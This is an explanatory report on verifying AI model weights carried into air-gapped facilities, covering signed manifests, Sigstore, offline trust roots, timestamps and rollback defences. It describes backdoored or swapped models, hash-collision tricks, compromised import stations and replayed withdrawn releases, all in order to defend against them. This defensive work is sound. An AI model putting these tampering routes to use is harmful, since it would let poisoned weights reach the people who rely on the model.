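# Integrity Checks for AI Model Weights Moved Across Air Gaps

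## What crosses the air gap, and where could it be altered?

Integrity checks for AI model weights test whether anyone has changed the files that hold a trained model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the model computes every answer from them and the user's input. Governments and companies run some advanced models behind an air gap, meaning that the protected network has no network connection to the outside. Users there cannot download a model from its developer, so someone has to carry the weights in. The people who rely on the model then need good reason to believe that the weights that arrived, and the weights now running, are the ones the developer released.

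Developers store weights in ordinary but very large files. A RAND (2024) study of how to protect weights from theft put the most advanced models in the terabytes (trillions of bytes). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which works out at roughly four and a half bits per weight. At sixteen bits each, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Outsiders can only estimate the size of closed models. The analyst Thompson reports one estimate, based on how many facts a model can recall, of about 9.7 trillion weights for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a plausible range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Even a model at the top of that range would fit on a case of portable drives.

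A release also contains files other than weights. *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, Liu's copy of an earlier Moonshot model, contains 62 weight files, configuration files, Python code and a chat template, a short text file that sets how software formats a conversation before the model receives it.

### Why anyone carries a model inside

Weights usually cross an air gap because the model is needed for data that cannot leave, such as classified material. The other reason for an air gap is to protect the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that expect attack by the most capable states, puts a developer's whole research network behind an air gap and confines the weights to smaller isolated zones within it, called weight enclaves. In both cases the network sits in a secure facility, a building or room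 with controlled entry. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the American government's version as having thick concrete walls, armed guards, and zones where nobody may bring in a phone or a USB drive. A delivery of weights on portable drives is therefore an authorized exception to the facility's rules.

The best documented delivery went to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to journalist Joshua Keating's *What happened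 when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, April 2026). In August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and its planned uses include studying how plutonium ages.

The accounts disagree about when Venado changed networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), from early May, describes the move as already under way; the laboratory's August statement places it "earlier this year"; Vox dates it to August. If the move happened in August, o3 may have been on the machine for up to three months before it joined the classified network, and a check made on the day of delivery would not detect changes made during those months. Neither the laboratory's August statement nor Keating's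 article describes any check on the files, but this is only weak evidence that none was made, since a weapons laboratory has good reason to keep its procedures private.

### An intact file and a secret one

Guards and locked cases protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of a weight file. Confidentiality means keeping information from people with no right to it. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", in the wording of US law repeated in the *integrity* glossary entry of NIST, the American standards agency. Either can fail without the other. A thief who copies the file leaves the original unchanged, so it will still pass every integrity check. An administrator inside the facility can overwrite part of the file without stealing anything or taking the file out of the building.

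Some defences work only against theft. Thiergart and colleagues cap the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave, so that smuggling out terabytes would take too long to be practical. The cap does not stop someone from changing weights in place. RAND similarly assume that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent, but size does not help against tampering, because replacing numbers with other numbers leaves a file the same length. RAND deliberately left integrity out of their study, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026) complain in *AI Integrity* that nobody has since produced an equivalent framework for it.

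An attacker might alter a model instead of stealing it in order to set back a rival. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, argues that the incentive to sabotage rises steeply once AI models do much of the work of AI research and rival countries are nearly level in AI. On this argument, progress may then be so fast that a side set back by sabotage never catches up. Banerjee and Aarne add the case of intelligence analysts whose model systematically underestimates an adversary's capabilities. They also describe backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input.

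Testing the model on arrival is a weak safeguard against this kind of change. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. It describes a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from the weights. The scanner did well on models of up to 14 billion parameters (roughly, the weights), but Kimi K3 is 200 times larger than the largest of these. The scanner also works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, which a careful attacker can avoid.

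Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend computing checksums of the weights and signing them. They are less worried about crude damage, such as random noise added to the weights, because developers save snapshots throughout training and would see the model's error rate jump. But a facility that has received only the finished files may have no training history to compare them against.

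### Hashes, signatures, manifests and attestations

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that software computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces a value beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The two hashes have no visible resemblance, even though the words differ by only one bit in the standard text encoding. A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long whether the input is a five-letter word or a 1.56-terabyte file, so a person can carry it on a slip of paper.

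A hash alone detects accidental corruption more reliably than deliberate tampering, because anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this weakness because only the developer holds the private key needed to make it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Since a model comes as dozens of files, the developer can sign a single list of every file and its hash, called a signed manifest.

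An attestation is a signed statement about what somebody built, measured or ran. In hardware attestation, a chip signs the statement with a key locked inside it. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the specialized processors that run AI models, to sign measurements of their own start-up software so that a remote party can verify them without trusting the computer that houses the chip.

### Six stages from developer to accelerator

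No public account describes a weight file's full route into an air-gapped facility. Together, the Los Alamos delivery, the SL5 draft and the practices of companies that publish their models suggest a route of six stages, though a facility may merge two of them or repeat one.

The first step is release, when engineers at the developer choose a checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights saved during training) and package it. If the company signs its models, whoever controls the private key signs this one. Many people may have had access to the weights by then. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An attacker with access at this point could swap the checkpoint before anyone signs it. If an attacker poisoned the training data earlier, the developer will sign the resulting model without knowing it is compromised. Banerjee and Aarne propose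 that developers sign checkpoints at each stage of development, which reduces the opportunities for a swap but doesn't protect against poisoned data.

The files then wait in staging, on machines outside the protected network, where the developer's delivery team or the receiving organization's staff scan them and copy them to drives. If those machines are connected to the internet, a remote attacker has a better chance of altering the files here than at any later stage. Thiergart and colleagues require staging areas to be physically separate from internal systems, with automated screening of incoming data and human review of anything flagged. Their screening looks for threats such as poisoned training text and prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules. Malware scanning also matters because, as Microsoft points out, an attacker can plant code in a model file that runs when someone loads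 it. But neither kind of scan would catch a few million weights replaced by other plausible weights.

A courier carries physical media across the air gap, as at Los Alamos, or technicians send the files over a one-way link, hardware that lets data flow inward only. Someone could swap or rewrite a drive on the way, and drives and links also corrupt data accidentally. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted media for large transfers between weight enclaves. Encryption stops a thief from reading the drive, but ordinary disk encryption does not reveal that someone has overwritten a block, so the receiver still needs an integrity check. The receiver cannot use a one-way link to ask the sender to confirm a hash or resend a damaged block, so everything needed for the check must come with the files or by another route.

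At import, a media custodian or another member of the facility's staff connects the drive to an import station, checks the files and copies them to internal storage. This is the natural place to verify a signature, because the files should still be identical to the ones the developer released. Relying on the station for this check also makes it a target. An attacker who controls it could make it report a valid signature for a bad file, or have it check the good file and then write a different one to storage. A subtler attack is to replace the trust root, the public key that the station trusts without further verification, with the attacker's own key.

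Inside the air gap, system administrators make exact copies of the delivered files for other servers and for backup, and these have the same hashes as the originals. Engineers may also make converted copies, whose bytes differ by design. A common conversion is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and speed up use. For example, NVIDIA used its own conversion tool to make *Kimi-K3-NVFP4*, a public quantized version of Kimi K3. None of the developer's original hashes will match a weight file rewritten in this way, so comparing hashes with the originals can't distinguish an honest conversion from one in which an engineer also tampered with the weights.

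In the last step, serving software controlled by the administrators reads the files from storage, divides the weights among accelerators and copies them into the chips' memory. The weights in memory can be altered even when the files are correct. The loading instructions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* switch on an option that allows Python code from the model's repository to run, and anyone who can edit that code can change what reaches memory. After loading, someone with enough privileges might overwrite the weights in memory while the file on disk still matches its hash. Thiergart and colleagues would permit only signed code in a weight enclave and would decrypt data only inside the accelerator, but they concede that today's commercial chips do not fully meet their requirements.

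### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose an operator has a valid signature for the files on a delivered drive. A month later, the facility's users are using a quantized copy that a colleague made on another server and loaded using software that nobody checked. The signature for the original files is still valid, so the operator may feel justified in saying that the facility has verified the model. That claim could mean three different things.

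A signed manifest can show whether a file is the one that was released if the checking machine is uncompromised and has the right public key, but it covers only the bytes that somebody actually hashed.

Comparing hashes is enough to check that an exact copy is faithful to the original. A converted copy's hash never matches the original's, so somebody has to show that the conversion alone accounts for the difference.

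Checking whether a given set of weights is what is now running means examining the contents of memory, along with the code and settings that act on them. The evidence has to come from the running machine, and even a perfect match between memory and the file on disk shows little if someone altered that file before import.

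## How does a signed manifest detect a changed weight file?

To find out whether a delivered weight file is the one the developer released, the receiver hashes it and compares the result with a hash that the developer signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for doing this, which a group of companies has agreed on and which is designed to work for models of any size and file type. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body that works on the security of openly published software. Its free program, model-signing, implements the format.

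### From files to a signature and back

The developer's engineers run the program on the folder that holds the model. It hashes the full contents of every file, using SHA-256 by default, and writes a list that pairs each file's path within the folder with its hash. It then signs the list with the developer's private key and saves the list and signature in one small separate file, leaving the weight files unchanged.

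*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how the receiver checks the model. The receiver's program first verifies the signature on the list of expected hashes, then recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares the results with the list. The model passes only if everything matches.

Suppose the model has files F₁ to Fₙ at paths p₁ to pₙ, and H is the hash function. The manifest is M = {(p₁, H(F₁)), …, (pₙ, H(Fₙ))}, and the signature is s = Sign(private key, M). The receiver builds a second list, M′, from the paths and hashes of the delivered files and accepts them only if s is a valid signature on M and M′ = M. If an attacker alters a file, M′ no longer matches M. The attacker could edit M to match the altered file, but s would then be invalid, and they can't produce a new valid signature without the private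 key.

If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases, such as this year's weights and last year's configuration, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason for signing one list instead. Hashing the whole model as a single block would also prevent mixing, but a user who needed only some of the files would have to hash all of them. CoSAI considered putting the signature inside the model file but rejected the idea because it would require adapting every model format in use.

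### What the signature file contains

The innermost of the signature file's three layers is an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. It has a subject, which identifies what the claim is about, and a predicate, which holds the claim. Descriptions of how OMS fills these in differ. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program's own introduction, describes the subjects as the pairs of paths and hashes. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a discussion among the project's developers, ralphbean says the subject is one root hash that stands for the whole model. The difference matters to people who write verification software but has little effect on security, because the signature covers the entire statement.

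The next layer is an envelope that holds the statement and its signature together, so nobody has to match up two files. The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. Sigstore is an open-source project that offers tools and public services for signing software. The program produces a bundle whichever signing method the developer chooses, so a facility will receive a Sigstore file even if it never contacts Sigstore's services.

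The receiver shouldn't trust a key merely because it came in the bundle. An attacker could alter the weights, build a new manifest, sign it with a different key and enclose the matching public key, and the bundle would be internally consistent. The receiver therefore has to tell the program which key, certificate or identity to accept. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library, this is the only step with no default setting.

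### Keys, certificates and identities

The simplest way to sign is with a bare key pair. The receiver needs only the public key, but nothing attached to the key shows whose it is or when it expires. A certificate binds the public key to a name and an expiry date. If receivers trust a developer's own certificate authority, the developer can issue certificates to its release team and replace the team's key without contacting every receiver. A self-signed certificate has no authority behind it, so it gives the receiver little more assurance than a bare key. With either a bare key or a certificate, the developer can keep the private key in a dedicated hardware device, which makes it much harder to steal.

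Identity-based signing, which the project calls "keyless", requires no long-lived private key. An engineer or an automated training job logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signing. The receiver checks the signer's identity, such as an email address, and the login provider. The signature remains usable after the certificate expires because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

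Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends identity-based signing as the default, partly because a company that watches the log can notice a rogue insider signing models in its name. Google, announcing the same release, adds that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a compromise. These arguments are weaker for deliveries to an air-gapped facility. A developer making them probably employs people who can manage keys, and it may not want a public record of when it signs. It could run a private Sigstore service, but the facility still couldn't look up new log entries. A certificate from an authority the facility already trusts seems simpler.

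### A two-terabyte example

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 TB, which the developer might divide into 400 files of 5 GB. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for all 400 files take up about 13 kB. File paths and text encoding make the signature file several times larger, but it would still fit in an email.

Reading and hashing the weights takes most of the time. At an assumed 2 GB per second, 2 TB takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the files are on portable drives that supply only 500 MB per second, it takes over an hour. Checking the manifest's signature adds a fraction of a second.

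Now suppose that something happens to file 217 on the way, or that a stray file joins the other 400.

| Change | What the receiver's program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of file 217 flips | A different hash for file 217; the other 399 match | Fails |
| File 217 is missing | 399 entries where the signed list has 400 | Fails |
| Someone adds a file | 401 entries where the signed list has 400 | Fails, by default |
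| File 217 has a new name | The right hash at an unlisted path, and nothing at the listed one | Fails |

Flipping a single bit in a file changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash, and so does replacing every weight. The check therefore shows which file changed, but not where in its 5 GB the change lies or how serious it is. To demonstrate what happens when a file is missing, Red Hat signed IBM's small Granite 3.2 model, deleted one configuration file and ran the check again. The program reported a signature mismatch. This wording is slightly misleading, because the signature on the list was still valid but the files no longer matched the list.

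The program needs to check file names as well as contents because loading software uses the names to find each part of the model. If an attacker swapped the names of two weight files, every hash on the signed list would still match a file in the folder. The program would detect the swap because it compares each file's hash with the one listed for that file's path.

An operator's settings matter most when files have been added. An extra file could hold Python code that the loading software runs, or a second set of weights that it loads instead of the first. The program rejects such a file by default, but Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* describes further exceptions: the program skips files belonging to the version-control tool git, and users can name other files to skip, or whole folders with everything inside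 them. In December 2025 a contributor, ralphbean (2025), proposed that the program also skip signature and attestation files by default, so that people could add new statements about a model without invalidating the original signature. The proposal is reasonable, but the program will not detect changes to any file it skips. A facility can limit the risk by loading the model from a folder that holds only the files listed in the signed manifest.

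Symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, create a similar problem because someone may redirect a link after the check. The program stops with an error if it finds a link, unless the user allows them. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a guide for users of its model-serving software, instructs them to allow links. An air-gapped facility could instead copy the real files into the folder and keep the stricter setting.

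### Why an altered file cannot keep the same hash

Detection depends on the second-preimage resistance of the hash function H. Given a file x, it must be infeasible to find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x). An attacker who intercepts the drives faces this problem because the developer has already fixed the original files and signed their hashes.

Changing the least significant bits of billions of weights would hardly affect the model, so an attacker has plenty of altered files to try. The receiver is protected by the number of tries needed to find one whose hash matches the manifest. For SHA-256 this is about 2²⁵⁶, and some shortcuts for very long files reduce it, but still to more than 2²⁰⁰. Even with those shortcuts, a machine that tried a billion billion files per second would need over 10³⁴ years.

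The attacker's task is easier if they also prepared the original file, because they can make two versions of the weights, one clean and one with a backdoor, and keep adjusting both until their hashes match. The developer tests and signs the clean version, and the attacker later swaps in the other. A collision-resistant hash function prevents this by making it infeasible to find any two different files with the same hash. Finding a collision takes far fewer tries than matching the hash of a given file, because each new file can match any earlier one. For SHA-256, it takes about 2¹²⁸ tries, or some ten trillion years on the same imaginary machine.

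Neither attack is realistic against SHA-256, but with older hash functions the difference between them can determine whether tampering is detected. An ordinary computer can produce collisions (two files with the same hash) for MD5, a function from the early 1990s that some download sites still use. However, nobody knows a practical way to match the MD5 hash of a file that someone else has fixed. A signed list of MD5 hashes would therefore still expose a courier who altered the weights, but might not expose an engineer who had prepared two versions with the same hash before the signing. The model-signing library offers only SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, and no one has found a collision for any of them.

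An attacker who changes a weight file can also overwrite a hash that travels beside it, so an unsigned hash is weak evidence that the file is intact, however strong the hash function. For this reason, the PyPI page for modelstamp, a small tool for labelling model files, tells users to sign the manifest of any file that crosses a trust boundary. NVIDIA's serving software compares checksums automatically after a download, but the user has to check the signature separately. A facility could easily rely on the automatic step alone, which would catch a bad download but might miss a deliberate replacement.

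### Hashing in parallel and in trees

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step needs the result of the one before, so several processors can't share the work on a single file. The model-signing program instead hashes many files at once. For models with very large files, it can also split each file into 1 GB shards and list a hash for every shard. In the 2 TB example, this would give 2,000 hashes totaling 64 kB. Shard hashes also locate damage more precisely, so a facility with one corrupted shard could replace 1 GB of data instead of 5 GB.

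A tree hash, or Merkle tree, divides the data into small blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. A change to any block changes the root. Because each block can be hashed independently, thousands of processors can work at the same time. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the 2 TB model has about 244 million blocks and a tree 28 levels high. To check one block against a trusted root, a verifier needs only that block and 28 other hashes, which total less than 1 kB. BLAKE3 has a tree of this kind built in, so the program does not cut files into shards when a user selects it.

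In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) used tree hashing to check a model as it loads. They argue that a system should ideally verify weights before every use, because an insider may alter the files in storage. Ordinary hashing makes this slow. GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a conventional processor. At that rate, the 2 TB model would take around 100 minutes.

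Sentry loads the weights into GPU memory and hashes them there. Each GPU thread hashes one 8,192-byte block, and the threads then combine the results in a tree. A model's layers are scattered around GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying them into one continuous stretch, which doubled the memory needed. Reading each layer in place using a lookup table was faster and used only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A slower version produces a separate hash for every layer, which is useful when engineers have retrained some layers and want to show that the others are unchanged.

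Sentry also tested lattice hashing, which adds the block hashes together instead of arranging them in a tree. The order of addition doesn't matter, so this suits training data that is shuffled as it loads. It is less suitable for weights because an attacker could look for a set of altered blocks whose hashes add up to the right total, and Sentry's 64-byte totals are probably too short to prevent this.

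Sentry's largest speedup over a conventional processor was 269 times, for hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-3, which ran slowly on the conventional processor. With SHA-256, for which that processor has special instructions, the speedup was at most about 30 times on the main test GPU and 52 times on NVIDIA's A100, a data-center chip. The conventional processor ran software that hashes one block after another, so a program that hashed many files at once would narrow the gap.

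It is uncertain how well this would work for a frontier model. The 2 TB model has about 600 times as many weights as the largest one in the tests, and a facility would have to spread it over dozens of GPUs. Each GPU could hash its own share, but the signed hashes would then have to match the way the facility divided the model. A Sentry hash also differs from the SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the usual OMS manifest would not work for this check. Either the developer would have to sign Sentry's hashes as well, or the facility would have to compute and sign them after verifying the files. Sentry can detect changes to the stored files, but Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check is secure, and an administrator who controls that machine could skip the check.

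### Who signs models now

The library reached version 1.0 on April 4, 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and the OMS format followed in June. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model of its own that it publishes in its NGC Catalog, which made it the first major model hub to offer signatures, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models under a company email identity, but its *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups.

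The main development in 2026 is signing support for models packaged as container images, the bundles in which many organizations store and deploy software. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview version of the tool, can sign and verify these images and compare files on a local disk with a signed image. PyPI (2026) dates its version 1.0.1 to April 27. Sigstore has also built an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of computers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the add-on as a way to validate signed models there, which could bring the check closer to the time a model is used.

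Adoption is still at an early stage. The library's October 2025 release is labeled "alpha" on its download page, and in 2025 its developers still hoped to build signing into Hugging Face and Kaggle, two of the largest sites for sharing models. The known adopters publish models that anyone can download. Developers of closed models rarely describe in public how they deliver weights to customers, so it is harder to tell whether they sign them.

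### What a valid signature proves

A successful check shows that someone able to use the signing key signed this exact list, and that the files had the listed hashes when the program read them. Maruseac and colleagues make the stronger claim that success confirms the model as "untampered and authentic", which holds only if nobody has stolen the key, compromised the checking machine, or altered the weights before the signing.

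The signer may not be the developer. NVIDIA's catalog marks a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as signed. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so the signature is good evidence that the files came from NVIDIA. Whether they match what Meta released depends on how carefully NVIDIA handled them. The timing also matters within a single company, because a signature can't reveal changes made before signing. CoSAI, like Banerjee and Aarne, favours signing at the end of training as well as at publication.

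A valid signature also doesn't show that the facility received the right release. The developer's signature on last year's model is still valid, so an attacker could deliver an old version with a known flaw and it would pass. The facility needs to know which manifest to expect. Red Hat's preview has a command that computes a single hash for a whole model, and a developer could send that hash by a separate route.

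A signature also does not show that the weights are safe. Google's guarantee to users depends on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, and CoSAI says that signing does not ensure a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the weights contain a backdoor when they are signed, every exact copy will still pass the check. CoSAI would like developers to add signed statements about training data and test results to the manifest. These would show who vouched for a model and what they claimed, but a signed test score is still only the developer's word that the test took place and the model did well.

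## How can a signature be checked with no outside connection?

Checking a signature is a calculation that an isolated computer can do by itself if it has the files, the manifest and the right public key. A connected verifier uses the network to check which keys to trust, whether anyone has reported one stolen, when the developer signed, and whether a public log recorded the signing. It may also check which release is the latest. An air-gapped facility needs the same information, but somebody has to bring it in, and some of it goes out of date between deliveries.

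| Information | How an isolated site gets it | What happens if it is old |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted keys | A trust file that arrives by a separate route | The site rejects models signed with newer keys |
| Revoked keys | A dated revocation list | The site accepts signatures made with a stolen key |
| Time of signing | A signed timestamp packed with the signature | Nothing, because the time of signing doesn't change |
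| Log entry | A proof packed with the signature | The site misses later entries in the log |
| Current releases | A signed list with a version number and expiry date | The site accepts a withdrawn model |

### Bringing in the trust root

GitHub lets developers attach signed statements to the software they build there, and it publishes a procedure for checking those statements offline. On a connected machine, the user downloads the signature bundle and a trust file, which holds the public keys and certificates that the verifier will accept. The user then carries both across the air gap, along with the software and the verification program.

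The trust file should not come from the same place as the signature. Sigstore gives the example of an attacker who has taken over the server that issues signing certificates. A list of trusted keys from that server would be useless, and so would a key that arrives on the drive with the weights. A developer could instead hand over its key in person before the first delivery, or read the key's hash over a secure phone line to someone at the facility.

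The verification program needs the same care, because it may contain its own trust root. The package described in pkg.go.dev's *trust* (2026) first looks for a locally stored trust root and, if it finds none, uses one compiled into the program. An attacker who supplies the program can therefore choose whose signatures it accepts.

Sigstore's operators also replace their keys, a few times a year according to GitHub. The trust file gives a range of dates for each key, so old signatures remain valid after a replacement. A facility with an old trust file can still check everything signed before the file was made, but it will reject a genuine model signed with a newer key. Staff who have seen several of these false alarms may ignore a real one. GitHub recommends making a new trust file for every import.

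A project's name can also mislead an offline verifier. If an automated job on GitHub signed the model, the certificate records the name of the project that ran the job. An isolated machine can't check whether a different project has since taken over that name. GitHub also records a permanent ID number for the project, so the facility can look up the expected number in advance and compare it.

### Stolen keys and trusted timestamps

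An old trust file does more harm when someone has stolen a key. GitHub warns that offline users will not learn of any revocation made after they created their trust file. Ordinary certificates have a similar problem, which certificate authorities address with revocation lists. Each list identifies the certificates the authority has cancelled, and normally includes its issue date and the date the next list is due. A facility can import the newest list with every delivery and reject a model if the list is more than, say, 30 days old.

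Revoking a stolen signing key can cast doubt on models that the developer signed before the theft. Suppose a facility is using a model signed in March, a thief copies the key in June, and the developer then revokes it. The thief can set a computer's clock back and sign an altered model so that it also appears to date from March. If the only evidence of a model's signing date is the date the signer recorded, the facility has to distrust both models.

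A trusted timestamp solves this. When the developer signs, a separate service signs a statement that the signature existed at that time. The thief can set back their own computer's clock but can't get the service to issue a March timestamp in June, so the facility can keep the March model and reject anything signed from June 1 onward. By default, the sigstore-go verification tool, as packaged by Debian (2025), requires either a timestamp in the standard RFC 3161 format or the time at which a transparency log recorded the signature.

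The timestamp travels with the signature, and the facility needs only the timestamp service's public key to check it. But some signatures come without a timestamp. Red Hat notes that when a developer signs a model with a bare key or its own certificate, the bundle's verification material is just the key or the certificate chain. A developer who uses this method, which seemed simplest for air-gapped deliveries, should therefore arrange for a timestamp separately.

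### Log proofs that travel with the signature

For models signed through Sigstore's identity-based method, the bundle also contains the log entry and an inclusion proof. The log is a Merkle tree, so the proof is the series of hashes that links the entry to the tree's root. If combining the entry with these hashes produces a root hash that the log's operator signed, the entry was in the log when the operator signed that root. A log with a billion entries needs a proof of only about 30 hashes.

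When Sigstore's Python software has a bundle, it checks the signature without querying the online log by default, according to a participant in *Pre-PEP discussion*, a forum thread about how the Python project signs its releases. The model-signing program uses the same software for identity-based signatures.

But the proof covers only one entry. An isolated facility can't search the rest of the log, so it depends on the developer to notice a rogue entry and send a warning. A developer that keeps its deliveries out of public logs can still use a trusted timestamp to establish the date.

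### A valid signature on a withdrawn model

All of these checks can succeed on the wrong model. Suppose a developer signs and releases version 4 of a model in March. In June the developer discovers that someone had poisoned the training data, withdraws version 4 and releases version 5. In September, before a courier takes version 5 to an air-gapped facility, an attacker in the staging area replaces it with version 4 and the original signature file.

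A signature file can't record a withdrawal that happens after signing. If a developer signs model weights in March and withdraws them three months later, a facility checking the files will still find that every hash matches the manifest and that the signature and timestamp are valid. The check passes because the developer did sign these files. The revocation list doesn't help because nobody stole the key.

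The Update Framework (TUF), a secure software update design under development since 2009, distinguishes two forms of this attack. In a rollback attack, the attacker tricks a victim who already knows of a newer version into installing an older one. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting old information, so the victim never learns that a newer version exists.

TUF's defence is a set of four small signed files, each with a version number and an expiry date. The root file names the keys that may sign the other three. The targets file lists each released file with its length and hash. The snapshot file records the current version number of the targets file (a large project may have several). The timestamp file contains the hash of the snapshot file, and an automated process re-signs it frequently. A verifier checks the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, in that order, before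 the software. It rejects any file that has expired or has a lower version number than the copy it already holds.

TUF can list any kind of file, so a developer could use it for models. The targets file would be a signed release list containing the hash of each current model's manifest. To withdraw version 4 of a model, the developer would publish a new list without it.

In the September example, the attacker now has to supply a release list as well. The current list doesn't include version 4, so the attacker would have to use an old one, perhaps list 9 from May 31. A facility that imported list 12 in July will reject list 9. A facility that has imported nothing since May has only the expiry date to protect it. If list 9 was valid for 90 days, it expired on August 29 and the attack fails. If it was valid for a year, the facility will install the withdrawn model.

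A short expiry date gives better protection, but it can leave a facility with no valid list between deliveries. Sending the list more often than the weights avoids this gap. A release list of a few kilobytes can cross a one-way link every week, even if the next 2 TB model is months away. The facility then treats a missing list as a warning. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signings "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat seems less narrow for a facility that gets only a few deliveries a year, each handled by people who could choose an older drive.

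TUF also reduces the need for a separate route. The user must get the first root file in some trustworthy way, for which TUF offers no method. After that, new root keys can arrive with ordinary deliveries, because the old keys sign the file that lists them. If the old root file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file must carry at least two signatures from the old set of keys and three from the new set. A facility that has missed several changes can follow the chain one version at a time if every intermediate file is on the drive. If an attacker has stolen enough root keys to meet the threshold, the chain can no longer be trusted and the developer has to deliver a new root file by a separate route.

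### Wrong clocks and lost records

Expiry dates work only if the facility's clock is right. If the clock is six months slow, a list that expired in August still looks valid the following January. If the clock is fast, the facility may reject a list that is still valid. Connected computers correct their clocks over the network, but an isolated computer's clock may drift or lose its setting after a power failure. TUF's specification leaves this as an open question and suggests that software may need a mode for users whose clocks are "supposed to be wrong".

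A facility can detect a slow clock by comparing it with the signed dates on its most recent deliveries. If the import station has already accepted a timestamp from September 3, a clock that reads June must be wrong. These dates set only a lower limit on the time, so a site that relies on expiry dates should also have its own time source, such as an atomic clock or a satellite receiver.

Checking version numbers doesn't require a clock, but it does require records of earlier versions. VMware, describing tests of TUF's reference software, explains that the program still uses an expired timestamp file to check for rollback. The facility can no longer rely on the file for current information, but it can still refuse anything older. An administrator who reinstalls the import station and deletes its old files removes this protection. The station will then accept any list that hasn't expired, even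 if it is older than one the station had already accepted.

An attacker who briefly controls the signing keys could also misuse version numbers by issuing a list numbered one billion, which would make every genuine list after it look like a rollback. TUF recovers by deleting the stored timestamp and snapshot files once the developer has replaced the keys for those files. An isolated facility can't do this until the new root file arrives.

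### From export to countersignature

GitHub's offline procedure is for ordinary software, but a facility can adapt it to weights. The order of the steps matters because the staging area is the last place with an outside connection.

The developer hashes and signs the model before export. In staging, the receiving team verifies the signature online and downloads the latest trust file, revocation list and release list. It then scans the files for malware and hashes them again, in case the scanner or anyone using it has changed them. The weights and supporting files cross the air gap together, except for any key that should travel separately. At the import station, staff copy the files to internal storage and repeat the whole check offline on those copies, which also catches copying errors. The extra hashing takes little time compared with the courier's journey.

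If everything matches, the receiving site can countersign. It leaves the developer's signature in place and adds its own signed statement that the files passed the check on a given date, using a specific trust file and version of the release list. CoSAI describes a similar role for companies that redistribute models, which can validate the producer's claims and then attach new ones. Servers inside the facility could check the countersignature with the site's own key, without needing an up-to-date trust file from outside. The statement would also record what the staff knew at import, which would help if the developer later reported a stolen key or withdrew the model.

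The site needs a way to issue and manage its own keys. A single key in a hardware device may be enough for a small facility. A larger one could run a private version of Sigstore, as Petrov (2026) did for an organization's internal network. Petrov set up a certificate authority and a log, connected them to the organization's login system, and collected their public keys in a trust file for the verification software. The published installation files needed several corrections, which suggests that the setup still requires specialists.

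Attackers also have reason to target a countersigning key, because anyone who can use it can sign altered weights. Keeping the developer's signature and manifest lets an auditor repeat the original check.

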